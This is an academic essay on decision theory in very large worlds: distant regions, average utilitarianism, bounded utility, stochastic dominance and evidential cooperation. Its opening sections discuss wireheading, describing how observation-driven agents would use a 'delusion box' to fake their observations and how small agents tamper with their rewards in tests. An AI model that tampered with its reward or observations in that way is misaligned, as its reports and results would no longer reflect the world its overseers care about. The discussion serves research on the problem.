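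*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a general version of the transmitter called a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is defined by its observations alone will use the box. For their agent, each extra step halves the value of success. If achieving the goal honestly would take 10 steps and faking it would take 3, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. An agent that wanted reports from the colony would use the box if it saw any chance that the box existed, because honest reports would never arrive.

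Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks only knowledge, and argued that it would not use the box consistently, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. They argued for these results but did not fully prove them. Daniel Dewey reached a related conclusion in the same year. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), Dewey argued that agents trained on rewards will alter their surroundings to get those rewards, whether or not they achieve what their designers intended.

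Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Small learning agents do it in practice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents whose reward levels off once they have enough of it. They solved a simple task in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they could also tamper with the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends designing agents that cannot control their own reward signals. This may work for tasks that produce an accurate signal, but the colony produces none that could reach home, so there is no accurate signal to protect from tampering.

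### Hibbard's answer and its limits

Hibbard proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then apply its utility function to the model. He explained the idea with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy, and he based this judgement on his picture of the world and not on anything he could see. In his formula, the utility of a history is

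u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where q is the model that the agent has learned and each z is one way in which the hidden parts of the world may have developed. The agent considers every such possibility, multiplies its value by its probability given the history, and adds up the results. The figure of 11.8 points for the launch comes from the same kind of calculation.

Hibbard gave an example of an agent that cares about something it never directly observes. The environment has three switches, and the agent sees only two. It scores 1 point whenever its action matches the third. The switches normally follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them breaks it. The agent can work out the state of the third switch from the other two, as long as it keeps watching them. It could also use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, but it chooses not to, because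 its guesses about the hidden switch would get worse and its expected score would fall towards one half.

Hibbard's example is a useful reply to the claim that a preference about something unobserved is incoherent, since he wrote one down and derived the resulting behaviour. However, his hidden switch affects the visible ones a step later, so the agent will see traces of it, whereas the colony's success leaves no traces at home. After the launch, a world-based agent can learn nothing more about the colony and has no reason to look.

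A verificationist might point out that Hibbard's formula still ultimately assigns a number to each history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) likewise extends a standard theoretical agent to a wide class of utility functions, all defined over histories of actions and observations. Such a function can give a higher value to histories in which the agent launches the ship. It can also account for death, because on one reading of the paper's mathematics a history may end, and the designer must then decide what each finished history is worth. A history that ends just after the agent has bought life insurance could score higher than one that ends without it. So preferences about the colony, or about one's children after one's death, may seem to be really about one's own history.

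The two descriptions can produce the same choices if the agent's initial beliefs are fixed. But suppose two agents care equally about the colonists, and one starts out more doubtful that the supercluster has habitable planets. The doubtful agent's function over histories has to assign a lower value to launching, so the two functions differ even though both agents want the same thing. If we describe their preferences as about the colony, we can give them the same utility function and explain the difference by their beliefs.

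World-based functions have their own practical difficulties. The designer has to specify what matters before the agent has learned its model, and Hibbard acknowledged that the specification might match nothing in the model. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The people at home would never discover a similar mistake about the colony, so they have good reason to check their assumptions before the ship leaves.

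*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies a problem that affects the colony more directly. It considers an agent that is meant to collect diamonds but can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Rewarding the agent for what it believes about the diamonds can solve this if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. However, if a model is trained only to predict future observations, keeping track of something is useful only if some possible observation would reveal it. The agent could still see the real diamonds by removing the pictures, but no possible observation would reveal the colony. Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor doesn't penalize a model for including distant galaxies because it ignores memory, but a real learner has limited memory and may predict events at home better if it leaves out everything beyond the horizon.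 Such an agent could have a utility function that gives 6 points to a thriving colony and still never launch the ship, because its model would not include the colony.

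## Can a region that an agent cannot affect still change what it should do?

The colony in the launch case exists only if people at home send the ship. An inhabited galaxy beyond the event horizon will fare the same whatever they do. Someone may care deeply about its inhabitants and still think she can ignore them when deciding what to do, since nothing she does will help or harm them. Whether she is right depends on the form of her utility function and on her rule for choosing.

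### When the distant galaxy cancels out

Suppose that her utility function is additive and that she follows causal decision theory, which judges acts only by what they cause. Write L(A) for the total value of the regions she can affect if she performs act A, and K for the value of the regions she can't affect. Then

U(A) = L(A) + K and U(B) = L(B) + K, so U(A) − U(B) = L(A) − L(B).

K doesn't affect which act is better because it is the same whichever act she performs. In the launch case, staying was worth 10 points and launching 13. If the galaxy beyond the horizon is a paradise worth a million points, the totals become 1,000,010 and 1,000,013. If it is a hell worth minus a million, they become −999,990 and −999,987. Launching is better by 3 points either way.

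She doesn't need to know what the galaxy contains. If she maximises expected utility, she adds the expected value of K to both options, and it cancels too as long as it is finite. Even if she thinks the suffering in the galaxy is the worst thing in the universe, it gives her no reason to launch or to stay.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a ranking of populations separable if adding the same beings to both sides of a comparison never changes which side is better. They use "background population" to mean all the beings whose existence and welfare a choice leaves unchanged, including any faraway aliens and everyone who has already died.

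The cancellation can fail if the utility function is not additive, as it is not for average utilitarians, people who value variety, and agents whose utility levels off as the world gets better. It can also fail if the agent does not maximise expected utility, because uncertainty about K may then affect which risks it should take. An agent that rejects causal decision theory may also treat K as depending on its choice if beings far away are likely to choose as it does.

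### Average utilitarianism and the Egyptians

Total utilitarians hold that the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare. Average utilitarians hold that it is the average. If N people have an average welfare of a, their total is Na, and adding n people at welfare w changes the average by

(Na + nw)/(N + n) − a = n(w − a)/(N + n).

The new lives improve the world if w is greater than a and worsen it if w is less. But a is the average over everyone in the universe, including people the newcomers will never meet.

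Suppose 990 people exist, nearly all in a distant galaxy, and an agent in our galaxy can create ten more at welfare 3 without affecting anyone else. If the existing average is 5, creating the ten changes the average by 10 × (3 − 5)/1,000 = −0.02, so an average utilitarian should not do it. If the existing average is 1, the change is +0.02 and she should create them, even though the ten lives would be the same in both cases.

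Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons*. If average utilitarianism were true, whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but he thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and the distant galaxy example is a version of it that involves space instead of time.

Remote facts can bear on a choice, so the objection, though strong, can't rest on a general principle that they never do. If an Egyptologist discovers that a papyrus is the only copy of a poem, people have a better reason to rescue it from a fire. The discovery matters because people want the poem to survive, and it would be lost with the papyrus. An average utilitarian would also have to explain why a child's life is less worth starting if the people who built the pyramids were happy, and it is hard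 to think of an explanation that doesn't just restate the view.

The problem is worse when the strangers are miserable. If the existing average welfare is −5, adding ten people at −3 raises the average by 0.02, even though each of the ten would have a life worse than no life.

### What a very large background does

Tarsney and Thomas proved that average utilitarians with a large enough background population rank their options as critical-level utilitarians would. Critical-level utilitarianism has an additive utility function, which subtracts a fixed critical level c from each person's welfare and adds up the results. For an average utilitarian, c is the average welfare of the background population. The formula above suggests why. If N is enormous, the denominator N + n is almost the same for every option, so the comparison depends only on n(w − a), the critical-level value of the new people.

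They also worked out how large the background has to be. Suppose that the critical-level view ranks option X above option Y, and write x and y for the number of people each option involves, not counting the background, and V for critical-level value. An average utilitarian will agree with that ranking if the background is larger than

(x·V(Y) − y·V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

For example, suppose there are 10 billion people at welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create 100 billion more people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, so an average utilitarian raises the existing people to 2, and would do so however many new people we could create at 1.5. Now add a background population with an average welfare of zero. With c = 0, the critical-level values are the totals, 20 billion for the first option and 160 billion for the second. The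 formula gives a threshold of (110 × 20 − 10 × 160)/(160 − 20), or about 4.3 billion people. If the background population is larger than that, the average utilitarian creates the new people.

The real background population is probably much larger. Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas also count animals. If 100 billion mammals were alive at any given time over the last 66 million years, and a tenth of them died each year, then about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived. Even if we treat them all as mice and discount them for their short lives and few neurons, they count the same as 2 × 10¹³ humans. That is over a thousand times the present human population, without including any aliens.

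Tarsney and Thomas applied this to human extinction. They compared preventing a catastrophe, so that 10¹⁷ future people can live at welfare 2, with raising the welfare of the 10 billion people alive now from 1 to 1.5. The table shows how many times as much good prevention does when the background population's average welfare is zero.

| View and size of background | Value of prevention relative to helping people now |
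|---|---|
| Average utilitarian, no background | About 2 |
| Average utilitarian, 10¹³ | About 4,000 |
| Average utilitarian, 10²⁰ | About 40 million |
| Critical-level utilitarian | 40 million |

These figures would change sign if the strangers' welfare were high enough. With a large background at an average welfare of 3, adding 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2 would make the world worse, so an average utilitarian would have a reason to let the catastrophe happen. Tarsney and Thomas think the average may be close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the background is mostly small animals. If it is mostly advanced civilisations, they say we can't tell. The limit result therefore makes the Egyptology objection worse in one respect, because strangers' welfare almost entirely determines whether a new life counts as an improvement in a large world, while the welfare of the people around us still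 has a large effect in a small one.

Several other non-additive views behave similarly. Variable value theories, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows, converge to the same critical level. How large the background must be depends on the particular theory, since one can be designed to stay close to total utilitarianism up to any population size. Some egalitarian theories converge to prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

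The result is stranger for a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person ranked just below. If the background contains enough people whose lives are slightly better than a certain excellent life, adding that life makes the world worse, even if the average life is far worse than the one added. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy".

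They also describe how someone could exploit an agent with non-additive values. Suppose that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, while the Andromeda Galaxy belongs to total utilitarians who can send us messages but can't otherwise affect us. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with welfare near zero and send us proof. We would then have to act almost as total utilitarians would, which is what the Andromedans want. We could not do the same to them, because the animals we bred would add the same amount to the value of each of their options and so wouldn't change their decisions.

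### A ceiling on utility

An agent may care about the total value of the world but care less about each addition, so that its utility approaches a ceiling. One attraction of a ceiling is that it stops the agent from staking everything on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. For totals of zero or more, a simple example is

f(x) = x/(x + 100),

which gets closer and closer to 1. Suppose that the agent can have a sure gain of 100, or an even chance of gaining 250 or nothing. If there is nothing of value elsewhere, the sure gain gives a utility of 100/200 and the gamble gives half of 250/350. The table adds value in places the agent can't affect.

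| Value elsewhere | Sure gain of 100 | Even chance of 250 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Sure gain |
| 400 | 0.8333 | 0.8333 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 0.990196 | 0.990219 | Gamble |

The gap in the last row is tiny, but an agent that maximises expected utility still picks the option with the higher number. The order changes because f curves sharply near zero and is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,250. On a straight line, the agent would compare expected gains, which are 100 and 125. Economists measure caution about risk by −f″/f′, which for this function is 2/(x + 100). It falls from 0.02 when the rest of the world is worth nothing to about 0.0002 when the rest is worth 10,000.

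The ceiling also gives less protection against long shots as K, the value elsewhere, grows. This agent will give up a sure 100 for a chance p of an unlimited payoff if p is greater than 100/(K + 200). That threshold is one half when K is zero, about 1 per cent when K is 10,000, and about one in ten billion when K is a trillion. If the universe is rich in value, an agent that adopted this function to avoid long shots will still have to take many of them.

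Not every ceiling has this effect. The exponential function g(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100) also approaches 1, but adding K elsewhere in the world multiplies every outcome's distance from the ceiling by e^(−K/100). With K = 0, the sure gain leaves the agent 0.37 short of the ceiling and the gamble leaves it 0.54 short on average. With K = 10,000, both shortfalls are multiplied by e^(−100), so the sure gain is still better. Agents with exponential utility are equally cautious at every total, so a known K never changes their choices, even though their utility is not additive.

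### Distant copies

Some people care less about numbers than about whether a kind of thing exists at all. Such a person might value a universe containing n elephants at n/(n + 1,000). If the last thousand elephants on Earth are the only ones anywhere, saving them is worth 0.5. If another million live on a planet beyond the cosmic event horizon, saving the thousand on Earth is worth about 0.000001, roughly half a million times less. She would therefore need cosmological evidence about a region she cannot affect before deciding how much to give to conservation.

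She might reply that she cares about the elephants' line of descent. Animals that evolved separately would not belong to it, however similar they were, so they would not make Earth's elephants any less precious. This preference is sensible and may be what most people have in mind when they want a species to survive. But this reply would not help someone who wants a certain kind of mind, or a certain symphony, to exist somewhere, because the symphony in the other galaxy would be the same music no matter who composed it.

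Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to people in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. If space is infinite, he noted, there should be an exact copy of each of us within about 10^(10²⁹) metres. He concluded that we have less reason to create many people here, because anyone we decline to create will be born elsewhere. He argued that we can rely on other regions for variety and concentrate on giving good lives to the people who already exist around us. He said he was confused about the underlying issues and unsure that the conclusion made sense.

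The first commenter asked how anything we do could matter if every possible life occurs somewhere and occurring once is all that counts. Yudkowsky's view avoids this to some extent, because he also wants as large a share as possible of each person's futures to be happy. But several commenters doubted that anyone could change such shares, since adding a finite number of happy lives to an infinite universe doesn't change the overall share of happy lives. Another commenter pointed out that concern for shares would lead us to neglect the people around us. Rare and exotic minds have few copies, so a few happy ones would raise their share a good deal, while ordinary humans are presumably common and would take much more effort to help in this way.

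Average utilitarians have the same difficulty with an infinite population, since no finite act changes its average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that they should then use the critical-level rule exactly, and count only the differences that an act makes. This requires a meaningful average for an infinite population, perhaps one found by averaging over larger and larger regions. The rule would let average utilitarians compare acts in an infinite universe, but people they cannot affect would still determine the critical level.

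### Uncertainty about strangers and local risks

The standard axioms of decision theory don't settle how cautious an agent that adds up value should be. They allow someone who cares only about saving lives to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Requiring everyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved would rule this out, but it would also require people to give up large and certain benefits for minute chances of astronomical ones. Tarsney (2019) argued in *Exceeding Expectations* that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can rule out most such overcautious preferences without this requirement.

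Tarsney's argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose that one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because both give the same chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2. Almost all decision theorists agree that one should never choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposed that this is the only requirement, so any undominated option is permissible.

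Suppose an agent must choose between doing nothing and a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death. If nothing else has any value, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to give a total value of at least 2, while doing nothing is more likely to give a total value of at least 0.

But suppose the agent is unsure how much value there is elsewhere (the background), and let T be any total. The gamble lifts the world up to T if it succeeds and the background was less than 2 below T. It drops the world below T if it fails and the background was less than 1 above T. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching T whenever the background is more likely to fall in the first range, which is twice as wide, than in the second. The gamble dominates if this holds for every T, which is guaranteed if the probability density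 of the background never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3.

This rules out distributions whose tails shrink faster than exponentially, such as a bell curve. A bell curve's tails fall off faster and faster, so at very low totals the narrow range becomes far more probable than the wide one, and the gamble fails to dominate however broad the curve is. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the universe meets the condition, because we don't know how many galaxies lie beyond those we can see or whether life there is good or bad on average. He adds that if an agent gives any credence to a distribution with tails that shrink slowly enough, its overall distribution will have such tails too. That seems right for a finite universe, but he says little about an infinite one, where the total may not be a number.

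He illustrated the result with a fairly narrow background, whose value is 95 per cent certain to lie within 500 lives' worth of its middle. Suppose that an act has a one half chance of causing a death and a smaller chance, p, of saving two lives. The expected number of lives saved is positive if p exceeds 0.25, and the act dominates doing nothing if p exceeds about 0.2523. If success would save 2,000 lives, the two thresholds are 0.00025 and 0.0030. So with this background, the agent must accept most ordinary gambles that are worth taking on average, but is much freer to refuse long shots.

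An agent's freedom to refuse a long shot depends on the size of the background uncertainty. Tarsney found that a small chance of an astronomical payoff can't dominate surely saving one life if the chance is below roughly one divided by the width of the range that holds half of the background probability. If that range spans a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a billion, however large the payoff.

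Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, called it absurd to replace expected value entirely with stochastic dominance, and preferred to keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. That criticism is compatible with Tarsney's result about the background. If an agent's expected utilities are finite and it maximises the expected value of any increasing utility function, it must also avoid dominated options. Uncertainty about distant places therefore constrains its local choices too.

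The proviso makes this consistent with the earlier discussion of exponential utility, which implied that an agent with that function can go on refusing a gamble whatever the background is. The function g has an upper bound but no lower bound, and it falls steeply as the total goes below zero. With the background in Tarsney's illustration, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity under g, so the agent can't use g to rank them. With a narrower background, expected utilities are finite and K cancels, but the only gambles that dominate are ones the agent would have taken anyway.

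### Is the result absurd?

Tarsney concluded that whether someone must take a risk with lives here can depend on her uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies whom she will never affect, and he acknowledged that this sounds strange. His defence starts with a case in which Methuselah is the only being who will ever have experiences. Methuselah can choose 100 years of happy life, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise nothing. Tarsney thinks either choice is permissible.

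Now suppose Methuselah has a box that will later add a random number of happy years to his life or subtract them. A negative total means years of unhappy life. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with half its probability between −10,000 and 10,000. The table gives his chances of reaching various totals.

| Total happy years | With the sure 100 | With the gamble |
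|---|---|---|
| At least −20,000 | 85.31% | 85.33% |
| At least 0 | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| At least 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 1,000 | 47.14% | 47.30% |

The gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level, including those not shown. Without the box, Methuselah could justify caution because it guaranteed him 100 happy years. Once he has the box, caution no longer guarantees those years, and the gamble is more likely than caution to provide them. Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a total utilitarian who can do the same amounts of good for other people and has the same uncertainty about welfare in the rest of the universe. Since she doesn't care whose welfare makes up the total, he concludes that she must gamble too.

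The argument about Methuselah is convincing because the years from his choice and the years from the box make up one life that he will live through. Oddly, the requirement comes from his ignorance. If he could look inside the box first, he would again be free to choose either option, whatever number he saw. Likewise, Alice would no longer be required to gamble once astronomers told her exactly how much welfare there was elsewhere.

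The step from Methuselah to Alice is less secure. If she cares only about the total amount of good in the universe, her case is the same as his. But she might care about how much good she does herself. Whatever the distant galaxies contain, the cautious option is certain to give people near her 100 extra happy years, while the gamble has a 90 per cent chance of giving them nothing. If she judges her options by the difference they make, the rest of the universe cancels out and the gamble no longer dominates. Tarsney's argument therefore applies to people who want the universe as a whole to contain as much good as possible, and many people who give to charity may not think of their aim that way.

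## Do correlated decisions give an agent a stake in unreachable regions?

Under causal decision theory, regions that an agent can't affect add the same value to each of her options, so they cancel out when she compares the options' total value. But if someone beyond the event horizon reasons very much as she does, her choice may be good evidence of what that person will choose. She should then expect different things of the distant region depending on what she chooses, although nothing she does will change it.

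### Evidence without influence

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. Each cares only about her own winnings. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting, so players who follow causal decision theory all defect and win $5 each. If they had all cooperated, they would have won $38 each.

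Now suppose that the other 19 players are exact copies of her, deciding in identical circumstances. She still can't cause them to do anything, but if she cooperates, she can be sure that they do too. Evidential decision theory compares the $38 she should expect to win given that she cooperates with the $5 she should expect given that she defects, so she cooperates. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. If the others are merely similar to her, her choice is weaker evidence about theirs, but she compares her options in the same way.

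Her choice can stop being evidence about the other players' choices if she learns too much about them. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has watched such games for years, predicts people's replies almost perfectly, and tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence, so an evidential agent defects. An updateless agent follows the rule it would have committed to before it heard the news. It cooperates, because everyone does better if similar players all commit to cooperating whatever they hear. The difference matters less for regions beyond the horizon, because nobody here has a record of how agents there decide.

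### An example with two regions

Suppose that two agents live in regions that can never interact. One values music and the other mathematics, and each counts its own good equally wherever it occurs. Each can produce 10 units of its own good, or compromise and produce 8 units of its own and 8 of the other's. Let p be the probability that the mathematician compromises given that the musician does, and q the probability that he compromises given that she doesn't. She should expect 8 + 8p units of music if she compromises and 10 + 8q if she doesn't. Compromise is better for her if

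8(p − q) > 2, or p − q > 0.25.

| p | q | Music if she compromises | Music if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 10 |

A causal decision theorist uses the same probability for both options, because her act doesn't influence his, so she always finds compromise worse by 2 units. An evidential agent that is indifferent to the other region also refuses, because it compares 8 with 10 in every row, including the last, where the correlation is perfect. It may be certain that its refusal means less music in the other region, but it doesn't care about music there.

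The threshold rises if the musician cares less about distant music than about music at home. If she gives distant music half the weight, p − q must exceed 0.5. If she gives it less than a quarter, even perfect correlation can't make compromise worthwhile. So correlation with distant agents doesn't give anyone a stake in their region, but it can let someone who already has one act on it.

### Oesterheld's compromise

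Oesterheld applies this reasoning to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many similar reasoners with different values. In one of his examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 by her values, or create a happy and interesting society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value one. An art lover in another world may have plenty of art around her and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the first agent creates the society, she has evidence that agents like the art lover will relieve suffering.

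He argues that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. If each favours its own values, it will sometimes take a benefit for itself when it could have given a slightly larger one to another, and they will all miss out on gains. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

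Choosing the weights is harder. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 leaves its own choices unchanged but gives it 100 times the influence on an unweighted sum of utilities. Treutlein argues against using a convention for rescaling utilities to choose the weights, and suggests that distant agents might all choose the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from the theory of negotiation. They would have to find it independently because they can't negotiate with each other.

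Agents' options may also differ so much that it is unclear which distant choices a choice here is evidence about. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, notes that broad resolutions are easier to match up. If someone resolves to avoid doing great harm to other value systems, it is fairly clear what the same resolution would mean for an agent in very different circumstances. (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the current name for Oesterheld's idea.)

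### Which values can take part?

Oesterheld lists five conditions for an agent to gain from the compromise:

1. The agent cares about states of the world, and not only about its own acts or states of mind.
2. It cares about what happens in places where other cooperators may live.
3. Others can work out what it values in enough detail.
4. Others have some power to promote those values.
5. Doing so leaves everyone better off than if each had looked after its own values.

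The second condition rules out agents that are indifferent to everything beyond their own region. Oesterheld describes an imaginary species, the Namuhs, who are excellent decision theorists but care only about other Namuhs, and whose bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. Nothing we could do here would matter to them. Another imaginary civilisation cares only about new mathematical knowledge, so a second proof of the same theorem has no value to it. Its values are not additive, and we could rarely help because its own mathematicians have probably already proved whatever we could prove. The fifth condition fails for two rulers with equal stocks of steel, one of whom wants only paperclips and the other only staples. Each paperclip made for one means one fewer staple for the other.

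An agent can have reason to help agents in a region it doesn't care about. Oesterheld gives the example of Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and thinks that no computation can be conscious. He is therefore indifferent to universes that a computer could simulate, but their inhabitants can still reason about decisions and may care about what happens in his universe. Oesterheld thinks that Luca should help them when he gives up little by doing so, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will promote his values in places he does care about. Luca would not have this reason if he were indifferent to every universe but his own.

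The same reasoning can apply to empty regions. Someone who sees no value in a beautiful dead galaxy might still leave it untouched because distant agents value it. Her restraint would be evidence that they make similar concessions to her values where they live. This reasoning requires that some agent care about the galaxy, even if no one lives there.

In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Lukas Finnveden considers who should take part in ECL. His advice is for people with what he calls universe-wide values. If such a person believed her acts had a large enough effect outside her light cone, that effect would dominate her choices. He thinks most people are more likely to hold such values as one part of a mixture, in which case the advice applies to that part.

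He distinguishes three groups whose universe-wide values such a person might have reason to promote. The evidence is best for other humans, because we know that minds like ours can come to hold their values, and we can help by supporting the people who hold them. Evolved aliens are harder to understand and probably less similar to us. The case is weakest for artificial agents whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended, because their minds and situations may be very unlike ours. He would be surprised if the argument gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of one's own.

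That discount affects how much it matters who settles empty space. Finnveden estimated that about a third of the space we could reach before any aliens did is space that only we could reach. So even someone who cared about alien values as much as her own would care roughly a third as much as before whether humanity settles space. Finnveden concluded that the argument should only slightly reduce concern about human extinction.

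### The Evidentialist's Wager

All of this depends on treating one's choice as evidence about other people's, which many decision theorists reject. A common objection is that evidential reasoning fails in medical cases. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk of death with or without the gene, but gum-chewers as a group die more often because so many of them have it. An evidential agent would apparently refuse the gum to avoid bad news about her genes.

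Oesterheld replies that the gene presumably works by making people want gum. An agent who decides by studying the statistics learns little about her genes from her decision, since her reasoning already explains it. He also argues that similar reasoners correlate because they carry out the same reasoning, not because they share an influence like a gene. The first reply is more useful to an evidential decision theorist, because her theory has no rule for ignoring correlations that come from a shared influence.

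A person might instead think that causal decision theory is probably right but still act on the chance that it is wrong. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should do so. In their main case, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only B, and is empty if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. Taking both boxes saves one more life than taking B alone, whatever the predictor foresaw, but taking B alone is strong evidence that ten people will live.

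If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected number of lives saved is 9.9 given that she takes only B and 1.1 given that she takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking only B by 8.8 lives, while causal decision theory favours taking both by 1. If she gives evidential theory a probability of 1 per cent and causal theory 99 per cent, weighting each difference by the probability of its theory gives 0.088 for only B and 0.99 for both, so she takes both.

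Suppose other altruists face the same choice, and her taking B is evidence that each of them is one percentage point more likely to take B. Each adds a hundredth of 8.8 lives to the evidential side, and 1,025 of them bring it up to 0.99. The causal side stays the same because her choice has no effect on theirs, so with more than 1,025 she should take only B.

The argument depends on whom she cares about. If only her own patients matter to her, the figures stay at 0.088 and 0.99 regardless of the number of correlated agents. If she gives patients elsewhere a tenth of the weight of her own, the argument requires ten times as many correlated agents. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that theories that discount value steeply enough by distance would block the conclusion, but they do not consider such theories leading contenders.

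However, the other altruists needn't live beyond the horizon. For the finite version of the Wager, MacAskill and colleagues point to the number of people who may live in the future, citing an estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone. We can causally affect many of those people, even though this particular choice has no effect on the choices they make. Someone indifferent to unaffectable regions could accept the Wager because of these future people.

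An infinite universe makes the Wager stronger but less secure. If it contains infinitely many correlated agents, the number of lives saved is infinite whichever boxes they take. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the acts over larger and larger regions centred on the agent. The evidential stakes then grow without limit, so any probability above zero for evidential decision theory is eventually enough to favour the act it recommends. But this rule can rank one world above another when both contain the same people with the same welfare and only their locations differ. Under some plausible assumptions, we can avoid that result only by accepting that many infinite worlds can't be compared.

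The premise that people should hedge between decision theories is also open to dispute. MacAskill and colleagues defend it by imagining a book from the future that costs $5 and reveals the correct theory. Each theory already recommends an act, so the $5 is wasted according to either one, yet refusing to pay seems reckless when lives are at stake. But a person who hedges needs a theory of how to hedge, and she may be uncertain about that theory too, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. In the infinite case, hedging may also seem too sensitive to doubt, because the smallest doubt about causal decision theory can settle a choice.

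Causal decision theorists can accept a weaker form of cooperation. If someone is going to copy them tonight, they will commit now to cooperating tomorrow, because that commitment will cause the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld points out that on the many-worlds interpretation, near-copies of everyone appear all the time, so such commitments could cover branches that have yet to split off. The commitments can't cover aliens in distant galaxies, who aren't copies of anyone here.

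### Ignorance of distant values

We know almost nothing about what distant agents want, but Oesterheld argues that this is no reason to favour our own values, because we don't know how common those are either. Even on Earth, any value someone holds probably has a rival that is about as common. We also don't need to identify a particular species, because helping any group of correlated agents is enough.

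This is persuasive if values elsewhere are spread fairly evenly, so that a poor guess about one group's values still benefits another. If they form small clusters with large gaps between them, a slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody. Oesterheld thinks both patterns are possible. He recommends measures that don't require detailed knowledge, such as encouraging moral reflection and leaving the decisions to better-informed successors.

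### Correlated with whom?

The correlation between any two people's decisions may be very weak. When Hofstadter ran a version of his game with friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, and several of those who cooperated gave reasons that had nothing to do with correlation. Oesterheld reports experiments on a similar two-player game, in which people defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 84 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know. One would expect that pattern if people treated their own choices as evidence, but psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind.

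He answers that a large number of agents can make up for weak correlations. If a billion agents are each 1 per cent more likely to cooperate given that we do, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do, but there is a limit to how common this can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

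However, some of those billion agents will share our values, and when they compromise, they produce less of what we value. Suppose that, besides the musician, there are a billion distant musicians and a billion distant mathematicians, each choosing between 10 units of their own good and 8 units of both. Her decision to compromise makes each musician more likely to compromise by an amount s, and each mathematician by an amount m. Each musician who compromises produces 2 fewer units of music, and each mathematician who does so produces 8 more. Her own loss of 2 units is negligible here, so compromise is worthwhile if 8m > 2s, or m/s > 0.25. The size of the two groups cancels out, so the result depends on how much evidence her choice gives about people with different values compared with people who share hers.

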